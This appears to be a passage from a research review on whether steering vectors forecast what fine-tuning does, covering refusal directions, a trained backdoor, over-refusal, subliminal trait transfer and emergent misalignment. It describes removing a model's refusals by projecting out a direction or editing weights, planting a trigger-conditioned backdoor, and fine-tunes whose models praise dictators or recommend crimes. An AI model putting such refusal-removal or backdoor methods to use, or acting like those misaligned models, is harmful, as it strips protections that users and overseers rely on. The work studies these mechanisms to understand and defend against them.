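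The table shows whether students learned an animal preference from lists of numbers. A dash means that the study doesn't bear on that combination.

| Student's training | Blank and colleagues | Nief and colleagues | Feng | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, Adam or AdamW | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LoRA, SGD | No | Yes | – | Yes |
| Full, AdamW, 10,000 lists | No | No | No | No |
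| Full, AdamW, up to 1 million lists | – | – | Yes | – |
| Full, SGD, 10,000 lists | No | – | – | Yes, but weaker |

Adaptive optimisers and low rank are therefore not strictly necessary, though they make the preference much easier to transmit. Feng also noticed that Blank and colleagues used the same random seed for every request when generating the number lists they released, which made the lists less varied. Variety matters most at high ranks, so this may have contributed to their negative result for full fine-tuning.

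These comparisons mostly concern whether the preference appeared (the behaviour claim). The best evidence on direction for full fine-tuning comes from Blank and colleagues' experiments with directly steered teachers, each of which supplied 100,000 lists. Full fine-tuning transmitted traits, though less strongly than LoRA. The cosine with the steering vector exceeded 0.3 for every trait, compared with more than 0.5 under LoRA, so a developer who plans to train all the weights can expect a weaker match.

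### A direction that depends on the prompt

Nief and colleagues found that the preference depended heavily on the system prompt. They trained students with Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, and then varied the prompt during evaluation. At rank 8, the student mentioned cats in 39.0% of its answers with the default prompt, 2.6% with an empty prompt and 1.0% with a prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT.

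They next switched LoRA on and off at individual tokens. Most of the preference remained when LoRA was active only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, but very little remained when it was active at every other token instead. A constant vector added at every token would not behave like this.

The change was nevertheless close to one direction in each weight matrix. For LoRAs of rank below 64, keeping only the largest rank-one component of each update preserved most of the effect. This component has the form u(a·x), and training had apparently learned an a that responds strongly to "Qwen". The vector u was less specific to that word. When Nief and colleagues copied the outputs of the early MLP layers from a student under the Qwen prompt into the unmodified model under the ChatGPT prompt, the preference appeared. This worked at many different tokens, though not at the last one before the answer.

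The steering test could therefore predict the direction correctly and still mislead the developer. Her vector might make the model cautious under any system prompt, while the fine-tuned model might be cautious only under the system prompt used in its training data. She should run both the steering test and the final evaluation under several system prompts.

### Facts the training data never state

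Wang and colleagues studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model learns something that is implied but never stated in its training data. In one task, the training examples give distances and directions from "City 12345" to known cities, and the model is tested on whether it can identify the city. In the risk task, described earlier, the model answers questions about its own attitude to risk.

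Their evidence that fine-tuning learns a steering vector comes from LoRA at a single layer of Gemma 3 12B. The best layer was 22 for risk, 2 for the function 3x + 2, and 15 for the city of Tokyo. LoRA at every layer almost completely failed the tests for cities and functions, perhaps because it overfitted the training examples. So for these two tasks, the finding applies to single-layer LoRA, a restricted kind of fine-tuning that generalised better than the usual kind.

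At the best layer, LoRA's outputs at 40 token positions were nearly parallel, as measured by the absolute value of the cosine. This measure ignores the outputs' lengths and treats opposite directions as the same. Wang and colleagues tested whether a constant vector could replace the outputs by averaging them and adding the result to the starting model. On the function task, this reproduced some of the learned ability, but less reliably than LoRA did.

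Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA on the risk, city and function tasks. Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the last token before the answer for risk, and only at the codename for cities and functions. The vector was constant in the city and function tasks, but its placement already identified the word the model had to reinterpret.

### Different vectors from different seeds

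The trained vectors for functions had very low cosine similarity to the obvious contrastive vector and to one another. A trained vector for one function was no closer to that function's contrastive vector than to those for other functions, so comparing them didn't reveal which function the model had learned.

The low similarity between runs may partly reflect how they started. Wang and colleagues began each vector as a random vector of length 1 and used no weight decay, a common technique that shrinks trained numbers towards zero. Suppose that only one direction u matters for the task, and that training adds cu to the random start. Two random starts are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the cosine between the finished vectors is about

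c² / (1 + c²)

If c is 0.5, the cosine is 0.2, even though both runs learned exactly the same thing. If c is 3, the cosine is 0.9. This calculation ignores how the optimiser rescales updates, and we would need the lengths of the trained vectors to know how much it explains. Training each vector from zero would remove the problem.

LoRA's output starts at zero, so it doesn't keep a random vector in this way. The low similarity between trained vectors may therefore exaggerate how much two LoRA runs would differ, but it could also reflect real alternatives, like the interchangeable circuits mentioned earlier.

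Wang and colleagues propose that the starting model already represents the hidden concept, and that both LoRA and a trained vector steer towards that representation. The success of the trained vectors fits this hypothesis, but the low similarities count against a simple version in which each concept has one direction that every method finds.

### A constant vector with a conditional effect

In another task, Wang and colleagues trained the model to choose the risky option when its prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise, a kind of hidden behaviour called a backdoor. A constant vector, always added at the last token, gave almost perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind, although one would expect a backdoor to need a change that depends on the input.

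Attention may explain this. Adding v to the last token's state changes its query by W_Q v, where W_Q is the matrix that computes queries. If W_Q v points along the trigger's key, the vector increases attention to the trigger. Without a trigger, there is no such key for the query to match.

Suppose the last token can attend to ten tokens with equal scores, so the trigger gets 10% of its attention. If the vector adds 4 to the trigger's score, the trigger's share rises to e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or about 86%. Information from the trigger can then push the model towards the risky option. The vector is the same for every prompt, but its effect depends on what the prompt contains.

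When Wang and colleagues restored the starting model's queries at the last token in every layer, the trigger stopped working. They describe this as preliminary evidence. It supports the idea that the queries play a role, but doesn't show that they responded to the trigger in this particular way.

The experiment did not show out-of-context reasoning. It tested whether the model could report that it had a backdoor, and the model scored lower with either the vector or LoRA than it did unmodified. Because LoRA failed too, we can't attribute the failure to the use of a constant vector, but we also don't know whether a vector could ever produce that kind of self-knowledge.

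Given this result, conditional behaviour doesn't prove that training made a conditional change. A constant vector might work even for a developer who wants caution only in financial conversations.

### A steering vector, or hers?

Wang and colleagues give good evidence that fine-tuning can learn something close to a steering vector, but it need not be the vector a developer extracted beforehand. The vectors they trained for functions worked but barely resembled the contrastive ones. They did not make this comparison for the risk task, which is closest to the developer's problem.

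Fine-tuning matched the contrastive vector much more closely in subliminal learning than in the function task. A likely reason is that the instruction used to define the vector also shaped the teacher's numbers, so training on them rewarded movement in that direction. The function task used correct input-output pairs, which rewarded any change that improved the answers and didn't favour the contrastive vector. The studies also differ in model, layers and starting point, so this explanation needs a separate test.

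To test this explanation, one could fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on cautious decisions written by people and the other on decisions the model itself wrote when instructed to be cautious. If the explanation is right, the second copy's shift should be closer than the first's to the contrastive vector for that instruction, even if both copies end up equally cautious. Until someone runs this comparison, a developer has more reason to believe that fine-tuning works through the steering vector's direction when the starting model generated the training data under the same instruction used to extract the vector.

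## Refusal: one direction that steers, and what training does with it

The evidence for a single steering direction is strongest for refusal of harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model they computed a contrastive vector, the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests, and projecting it out made them comply with harmful ones.

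Later studies found much the same. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered three smaller models with vectors of this kind. The models complied with at most 3% of harmless requests when the vector was added, and with 80–85% of harmful requests when it was subtracted. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, extracted the vector from English prompts and found that projecting it out also weakened refusals in 13 other languages. Vectors from German, Chinese and Thai prompts also weakened refusals across languages, and the vectors from different languages were roughly parallel.

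This is good evidence that finished chat models depend on the direction to refuse. But all these models had learned to refuse before anyone computed the vector, so the results can't show how they learned it. Safety training may have strengthened an existing direction or built a new one.

### Did the direction exist before safety training?

To find out, one has to test base models, which have only been pretrained. Arditi and colleagues report in an appendix that base models already express the refusal direction. That could mean only that the direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in base models, and does not yet cause them to refuse.

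Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat model's refusal vector to the base model raised refusals to over 88%, and projecting it out nearly eliminated them. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training had reinforced a mechanism these two models already had, which this report calls reweighting.

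In their third model, LLaMA 1 7B, a vector from the base model passed the steering test by inducing refusals in that model. But projecting that vector out of Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 1, did not remove Vicuna's refusals, whereas projecting out Vicuna's own vector did. This comes close to a real test of the forecast, and the result contradicts the claim that the fine-tuned behaviour depends on the same direction. One likely reason is that the base vector induced a different behaviour. The steered base model often claimed not to understand the request or to be incapable of it, while Vicuna gave long moral explanations. Scoring based only on phrases such as "I cannot" would count both as refusals.

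The difference between the models may come from their pretraining data. LLaMA 1's web data predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while Qwen's and Gemma's pretraining text may include refusals written by chatbots. If so, the Qwen and Gemma base models had in effect already received some refusal training. One of the authors later tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public dataset called the Pile. It refused 13% of harmful requests, but when the prompt began with a description of a helpful assistant, it refused all of them, often by claiming incompetence. Refusal rates in base models therefore depend heavily on the prompt.

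Most of the successful transfers also went from the trained model back to the base model, as when Kissane and colleagues moved the chat model's vector into the base model. A forecaster has only the base model's vector and needs it to work after training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports a test of this forward transfer, which steered fine-tuned models with the base model's refusal vector and compared the effect with that of each model's own vector. The base vector transferred only to a limited extent, even in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the two models in which the backward transfer had worked.

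Both results make sense if training kept an old direction and added another. Suppose refusal in the base model depends only on the first of two entries, and its refusal vector is (1, 0). After training, refusal depends on the sum of the two entries, and the chat model's vector is (1, 2). Moved back to the base model, the chat vector supplies 1 in the entry that matters, just as the base vector does. Moved forward, the base vector supplies 1 where the chat vector supplies 3. Training would then have partly reweighted the old direction and partly taken a new route. (The numbers are invented, and neither study tested this explanation.)

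*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) examined checkpoints from successive training stages of OLMo-2 1B. The refusal direction had a negligible effect in the base model but worked after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. The model's small size probably doesn't fully explain this, since the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, which is half as large, already responded to a refusal direction. Whether the direction exists before fine-tuning therefore seems to vary between models, so the developer needs to check her own.

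### How training could build a single direction

Labunets also offers an explanation of why refusal ends up so concentrated. Suppose training pushes the model to begin its answer with the token r. At the end of the network, gradient descent then pushes the final hidden state along

e(r) − Σ p(y) e(y)

where e(y) is the fixed vector for token y, p(y) is the probability the model currently gives it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If nearly every refusal in the data starts with "I'm sorry", e(r) is the same for every harmful prompt. The pushes then largely agree, unless the second term varies a lot. Like the earlier argument about DPO, this leaves open how a push on the activations becomes a change in them.

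To measure how concentrated the pushes are, Labunets uses the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It is 1 if all the rows lie on one line, and 4 if they spread equally over four perpendicular directions. For a matrix that records which first token each training example calls for, the stable rank is

1 / (share of examples with the most common first token)

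It is therefore 1 if every refusal opens with the same token, and 4 if four openings are equally common.

In OLMo-2 1B, single steps of refusal training caused activation changes that partly overlapped with the refusal directions, and both had similarly low stable rank. Fine-tuning on refusals with more varied openings raised the stable rank, and projecting out a single direction then removed less of the refusal. These results support the first-token explanation, but they don't show that first tokens account for the whole direction, because the overlap was partial and the study covers one small model.

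The same could happen with the developer's cautious examples. If every answer opens with the same words, the fine-tuning shift may lie close to one line. That line would partly reflect the opening words and might have little to do with her caution vector. So she can't treat a concentrated shift as evidence for the direction claim until she has compared it with the vector.

### One refusal direction or several

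In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) challenged the single-direction account by searching for cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular vectors with weights of zero or more. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The 256 vectors they sampled from each cone had the expected effects on refusal.

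Finding several perpendicular directions doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two entries of its activation exceeds 3, and take one direction along each entry. A harmful prompt gives (2, 2), so the model refuses. Projecting out the first direction leaves (0, 2) and projecting out the second leaves (2, 0), so the model complies either way. For a harmless prompt at (0, 0), adding 4 along either direction produces a refusal. Both perpendicular directions therefore pass both of Arditi and colleagues' tests, although the model decides using a single sum. The cones also came from optimisation, which can find directions that work even if the model rarely uses them in normal operation.

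In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used contrastive vectors instead and looked at more kinds of refusal. Their 11 categories included hate speech, incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities and harmless requests that look dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between the vectors for two categories was typically 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

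Steering with any of the 11 vectors nevertheless had a similar effect on the model's refusal rate. At the strengths reported for Gemma, the model refused 92–100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93–100% of the harmless ones. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as sharing one control knob. The similar rates support this less than they seem to, because any vectors strong enough to make a model refuse nearly everything will produce similar refusal rates. At lower strengths, the vectors for categories unrelated to safety took effect slightly more gradually.

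The wording of the refusals did differ. The vector from requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that the model isn't human, and the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Projecting out the safety vector suppressed most safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the requests that were unclear, incomplete or beyond their abilities. A vector computed from a mixture of all the categories suppressed refusals much more broadly. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders and found a small set of features common to all the categories and many others specific to a style or subject.

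The contrast prompts used for a forecast should therefore match the refusals in the training data. If a developer computes her vector from dangerous requests and then trains the model to decline vague ones, the cosine between her vector and the shift from training might be only 0.5, even if training reuses the common core. A quarter of the shift's squared length would then lie along her vector.

Refusing a safe request by mistake seems to involve still other directions. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared correct refusals in Llama-3.1-8B with mistaken ones on tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, for example a refusal to analyse the sentiment of a sentence about killing. Projecting out a single vector lowered refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. Mistaken refusals varied by task and spread over more dimensions, and their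 average direction had a cosine of only 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17. The data may partly explain this contrast, since the harmful examples (direct instructions and requests to rewrite harmful text) covered fewer kinds of task than the safe ones.

Differences between refusal directions may also reflect the order in which a model learned to refuse. Models usually learn to refuse dangerous requests and questions they can't answer at different training stages, from different data. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) removed this difference by training Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in both kinds of refusal under one protocol. Safety training followed by knowledge training still produced many safety refusals but substantially reduced general ability and factual accuracy, while the reverse order preserved both. Finding several refusal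 directions in a finished model therefore doesn't show that they were separate before training, or that another training order would have separated them in the same way.

### Different vectors, interchangeable circuits

Cheng and colleagues give the best reply to the claim that different directions mean different mechanisms. They compared three refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B: one contrastive, one trained on example answers, and one trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The cosine similarities between them were only 0.10–0.42.

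For each vector, Cheng and colleagues looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that is enough to produce the steering effect. About a tenth of the connections after the steering layer reproduced 85% of the effect. The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by about 90%, measured as the share of the smaller circuit also found in the larger one. When they steered with one vector but allowed changes only in the circuit found for another, most of the effect remained. Random circuits twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

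A random circuit is a weak control, because many of its connections may have little effect on any answer. A circuit for another behaviour, such as brevity, would be a better comparison. It would show whether the shared connections are specific to refusal or are involved in any change to the model's output.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how the vectors act on attention. Attention scores determine which earlier tokens the model reads from, and the value vectors determine what it reads from them. Freezing the scores at their unsteered levels reduced the steering effect by an average of 8.83% across three models. Freezing the values reduced it by 64%. So the refusal vector mostly changes what the model reads from earlier tokens, and only slightly changes which tokens it reads from. The backdoor vector described earlier seemed to depend on attention queries, so this result may not extend to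 other behaviours.

These findings make a low cosine weaker evidence against the forecast. A developer's vector and the fine-tuning shift could point in different directions and still drive the same later computations. But Cheng and colleagues compared three steering vectors in models that already had a working refusal mechanism, and they did not fine-tune any models. To extend the result, one could add the fine-tuning shift to the starting model, find the circuit it acts through, and check whether that circuit also carries the effect of the developer's vector. That test would cover only the layers after the steered one. Fine-tuning also has to change how the model produces the direction, a step that steering skips by adding the vector directly.

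### Fine-tuning after an edit to the weights

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model relearns a behaviour after its known direction has been suppressed. They built steering edits into the weights of five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit reduced refusal, and the other shortened answers by amplifying a direction for brevity. They then fine-tuned all the weights of the edited models on ordinary data.

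They used two kinds of training. The first, SFT, ran on 262,144 general instruction examples, of which they estimate 0.1%, or about 260, were refusals. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model writes its own answers and learns from the scores a separate reward model gives them. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF |
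|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |
| Average | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |

SFT reversed an average of 69% of the edit's effect on refusal. The reversal looks complete in SOLAR, but the edit was probably still suppressing some refusals, since SFT also raised the unedited model's refusal rate from 60% to 79%. RLHF reversed only 2% on average. A likely reason is that RLHF can reward only answers the model produces, and the edited models rarely refused. The RLHF runs also used different data, fewer steps and a lower learning rate, and Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the gap to the methods themselves.

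The brevity edit mostly survived training. It cut the average answer from 107.8 tokens to 60.7, and the average was 68.6 after SFT and 59.4 after RLHF. The three Llama models kept their short answers under both kinds of training. After SFT, SOLAR went back to its original length, and Qwen lost most of the effect, though its answers had been only 31 tokens long to begin with. Glass and colleagues think the edits fared differently because the SFT data contained explicit refusals but few examples that directly opposed brevity. Varying the share of refusals in the data would have tested this, but they didn't do so.

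To see whether training had undone the edit, they measured how strongly the edited matrices wrote along the steering direction d. If |dᵀW| is the size of the weights that write along d, the share of the edit that training restored is

ρ = (|dᵀW_tuned| − |dᵀW_edited|) / (|dᵀW_original| − |dᵀW_edited|)

This share averaged 1.0% for refusal after SFT and stayed below 2% in all 20 runs. Models that recovered more of the behaviour did not recover significantly more of the edit. The new weights along d also had little in common with the old ones. Their average cosine similarity was 0.071 in the runs where the edit had removed the direction completely. Glass and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had restored refusal through other pathways.

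### Is this a fair counterexample?

The result shows that a behaviour can return while the weight edit stays almost intact. The activations may still use the old direction, though, because a small change in weights can have a large effect on the prompts that matter.

Suppose a matrix originally writes along d with the weights (10, 0.1), and that harmful and harmless prompts differ only in the second input, by 1. The edit changes the weights to (0, 0), and fine-tuning then makes them (0, 0.1). The component along d differs by 0.1 between the two kinds of prompt both before the edit and after fine-tuning, so in this invented case training has restored the whole distinction along the old direction. Yet only 1% of the edit has been reversed, and the cosine between the new weights and the original ones is 0.01, which would suggest that training had used a different direction.

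Some of the evidence fits this possibility. Across all runs, fine-tuning changed the weights along d 2.9 times as much as along random directions, so training did act on d. A large ρ was also never likely. Fine-tuning changed the weights along a typical random direction by only about 0.55% of their original size. Restoring a direction that the edit had completely removed would have required a change of about 100%, some 180 times as large. Glass and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't identify the new pathway or check whether d still controls refusal after fine-tuning. Projecting d out of the retrained model's activations would help settle this, because if refusals continued, the model would have another way to produce them.

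Even if training did bypass d, it started from a model with d already removed. The forecast is about a starting model with d intact, where training might well have strengthened it. The same limit applied to training with a direction blocked, but the block was weaker here because fine-tuning could write along d again.

Glass and colleagues didn't run the steering test on the edited models before fine-tuning, but the models may have passed it. Although the edit stops a model from writing along d, later layers can still respond to whatever a researcher adds there. If adding d made an edited model refuse, a developer would have predicted that training would turn d up, which would make the edited models a more serious problem for the forecast. A successful steering test shows that later layers respond to a direction, but not that earlier layers write anything along it for training to amplify.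 The developer can check this by measuring whether the component along her vector already varies between the prompts that should and shouldn't produce the behaviour.

Differences between the models hint that SFT reverses the edit's effect more easily when part of the direction remains. In the three Llama models, the edit removed the direction completely, and SFT reversed 44–62% of its effect. In Qwen and SOLAR, the edit only weakened the direction, by different amounts in different layers, and SFT reversed 85% or more. But the two groups come from different model families, so the difference in recovery may have nothing to do with the edit.

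The study is good evidence against the strong claim that training must restore a behaviour by restoring the weights that used to produce it, but much weaker evidence against the forecast itself. About 260 refusals among 262,144 examples restored most of the behaviour, which suggests that the models still had much of what they needed to refuse. That may include the features that Joad and colleagues found across many kinds of refusal.

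### Training that spreads refusal out

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes defensive training that leaves several refusal directions active in the final model, so that refusal doesn't depend on a single one. In Llama 3 8B, eight of the directions identified during training were significantly more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Five of these each reduced compliance with harmless requests to below 80% when added alone. Two Gemma 2 models gave similar results, with six such directions in the smaller model and four in the larger. Labunets' varied refusal openings had a related effect without targeting any particular direction.

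With this kind of training, a refusal vector could pass the steering test and move further in the predicted direction during fine-tuning, yet fail the dependence check because the model still refuses through other directions. A developer who expects defensive training should therefore forecast how much refusal will remain after she projects out her vector alone, and how much after she projects out the whole set of directions.

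## Character traits and emergent misalignment: directions fixed before training

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples of one narrow kind can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), who discovered it, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security holes. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned. Some praised dictators or recommended crimes. On a broader set of 48 questions, the rate was 6%. Presenting the same code as material for a security course removed most of the effect.

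This case suits the forecast better than refusal does, because a researcher can extract a direction for bad character from an ordinary chat model before fine-tuning it. Predicting the behaviour is also not trivial, since the training examples never show it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf followed this order. A judge model rated each answer's alignment and coherence out of 100. Following Betley and colleagues, he counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

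The effect doesn't appear in every model. Nadaf cites Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models.

### Vectors for character traits

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, made contrastive vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy. One prompt tells the model to show the trait and another tells it to do the opposite. The model writes answers under both, and a judge discards any that are incoherent or don't fit their prompt. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets of remaining answers. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe this method and build on it in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*.

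A trait vector exists before any fine-tuning. Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues found that trait vectors predicted how fine-tuning would change behaviour and could be used to steer that change in both directions. However, negative traits tended to move together, so movement along the "evil" vector may partly reflect another negative trait.

Chen and colleagues also screened training data in advance, using a measure called projection difference, which Drake and Eberstadt describe as based on projections onto the trait vector. This screen estimates how far the particular training data push the model along the vector, which the steering test does not. For example, a vector for evil may steer a model strongly, but that is no reason to expect training on recipes to move the model along it.

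In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for any change in the activations' projection onto the trait vector. The penalty didn't work, because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. So training can use other directions when the loss penalises the usual one, but this doesn't show that it does so without the penalty.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. Models at this stage don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character called Alex and asked what he would do. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model, although later ones had more effect. Humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Results for Apertus-8B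 were qualitatively similar.

For refusal, this kind of forward transfer had only limited success. The evidence doesn't fully support Moskvoretskii and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, so about 91% of their squared length lay along other directions. A chat model can also respond to an old vector without having learned anything through it. Testing whether it had would require fine-tuning for one of the traits and measuring the shift along the vector.

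### Directions found in models that were already misaligned

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of one model on different kinds of bad data and computed a direction from each misaligned copy. Nadaf reports that the cosine between any two of these directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction at every layer reduced its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at a single layer reduced them to 4%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data reduced their misalignment by 78% and 90%.

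Raw cosines can exaggerate this kind of agreement. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by whitening, which rescales the activations so that no direction dominates. Their directions for risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice had a raw cosine of 0.57, but only 0.04 after whitening. Insecure code and bad medical advice had the largest whitened cosine of any pair, at 0.27. Separate training runs on the same insecure code gave 0.75–0.84. This suggests that the directions for different kinds of bad data overlap in part, but that much of each is specific to its data.

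As another safeguard, Nadaf took three published models, misaligned by training on medical, financial and sports advice, and removed the component common to their shifts. The remaining agreement was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters after the same procedure. Adapters trained on harmless advice would have been a stricter control.

Soligo and colleagues also compared their misalignment direction with the direction that fine-tuning wrote. A rank-one LoRA can write only along its vector u, and the cosine between u and the misalignment direction was 0.04. From the weights alone, one would have concluded that training had not used the misalignment direction.

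Nadaf lists reasons why that conclusion would be too strong. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, a cosine of 0.04 is about 2.9 standard deviations above chance. Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's update cut misaligned answers from 17% to 13%, so even this small overlap contributed to the misalignment. The difference vectors also converged downstream, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. Soligo and colleagues concluded that the adapter's effect depends on the misalignment direction. The adapter writes mostly along other directions, and later layers turn much of what it writes into movement along the misalignment direction.

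A vector taken from a finished fine-tune can induce more misalignment than the fine-tune did. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and added three times the resulting shift to the starting model. The steered model gave coherent answers to harmful requests more often overall than the fine-tuned one. Because they tripled the shift, the result is weak evidence of how much of the fine-tuned behaviour the shift accounts for. Cao and colleagues also cite Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), who trained vectors to make a model write vulnerable code and found that these could produce harmful answers to unrelated questions. A forecaster could make such vectors before fine-tuning.

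### A persona subspace saved in advance

Nadaf extracted his directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model wrote an answer under a neutral prompt, then processed that answer twice, once after a description of the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the writer as carefully cautious. Because the answer was the same both times, the difference in activations reflected what the model had been told about the writer. Chen and colleagues' vectors lack this control because they were computed from evil and harmless answers, which differ in wording.

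He repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code) and kept four main directions per domain. The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, where 1 means identical. This was 657 times the overlap of random subspaces (0.00078), but subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801, which makes the ratio less impressive. Only 18% of the shared persona subspace lay inside the shared style subspace, a more informative result, so the persona directions are mostly not a matter of tone.

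For the interventions, Nadaf saved up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 before he trained any model. He then ran a steering test, adding the leading direction at all three layers with a strength set as a fraction of the activation's typical length.

| Strength | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% |
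| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% |

Random vectors of the same length produced no misaligned answers at strengths up to 0.30, so the persona direction passed the test, but only when the added vector was large. It had almost no effect until the vector was a fifth as long as the activation, and at half the activation's length the text became incoherent. Because small additions did so little, the result only moderately supports the prediction that training will work in the same way.

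Nadaf next fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice with LoRA. After ordinary training, 27.7% of answers were misaligned. When he projected the persona subspace out of the activations on every forward pass during training, but not during evaluation, none of 2,100 answers was misaligned. Projecting out a random subspace of the same rank left the rate at 27.5%. The result held when he trained on dangerous sports advice instead. After a second pass through the financial data, the rate was 0.02% with the persona subspace projected out, compared with 25.3% for ordinary training.

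The projection could have damaged the model's usual assistant character, because the persona subspace overlapped with a known direction for that character (cosine 0.565). Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the training, and the rate was again 0.0%.

The experiment comes closer to a full test of the forecast than anything in the refusal literature, because the directions were fixed before training, passed the steering test and then turned out to matter in training. However, the steering test added one direction per layer, while the projection removed up to four. The random control is also weak, because removing a random subspace takes away very little of the model's activations. Nadaf acknowledges that he didn't run a control matched for how much the model uses the subspace. The shared style subspace would be a natural candidate.

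### The narrow behaviour vanished too

Before the experiment, Nadaf required the rate of risky financial advice to stay within 5 percentage points of the rate after ordinary training. The model's rate fell from 90.2% to 0.0%. A model that had learned nothing from the data would also score zero on both risky advice and emergent misalignment, so the main result has at least two explanations. The projection may have removed a direction that emergent misalignment depends on, or it may have stopped the model from learning to give bad advice of any kind.

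A model trained on harmless data under the same projection kept its behaviour completely. Nadaf points out that this comparison is uninformative, although it seems to favour the first explanation, because he scored the narrow behaviour with the same alignment ratings as the broad one. Anything that raises alignment everywhere will therefore make a harmful fine-tune seem to have failed and a harmless one seem to have succeeded.

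A third possibility is that the model learned the bad behaviour but the evaluation masked it. The model's persona component was set to zero during training and restored for the evaluation. Because the starting model is normally careful, the restored component may have pushed the model towards caution. Evaluating the model with the component still set to zero would help settle this.

Drake and Eberstadt's similar experiment on insecure code, described earlier, had a smaller effect and caused less collateral damage. About a third of the misalignment remained, and 8.0% of the model's coherent code was still insecure, compared with 10.4% for the random control. The results probably differ because any character can write code with security holes, whereas giving reckless financial advice is part of being a reckless character. If so, projection will separate the broad behaviour from the narrow one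 only when the narrow one doesn't depend on the persona.

### Why "the same direction" claims too much

Two further experiments by Nadaf limit what can be concluded from the success of the training-time projection. In one, he projected the persona subspace out of a published model, already misaligned by fine-tuning on financial advice, while it generated answers. In the other, he left the activations alone during training and removed the subspace from the weight gradients, so that no update could write along it. The table compares each intervention with its own baseline.

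| Intervention | Baseline | Persona subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out of activations during training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Project out of activations after training | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Remove from the weight gradient | 26.7% | 26.6% | – |
| Keep only this part of the weight gradient | 26.7% | 11.5% | – |

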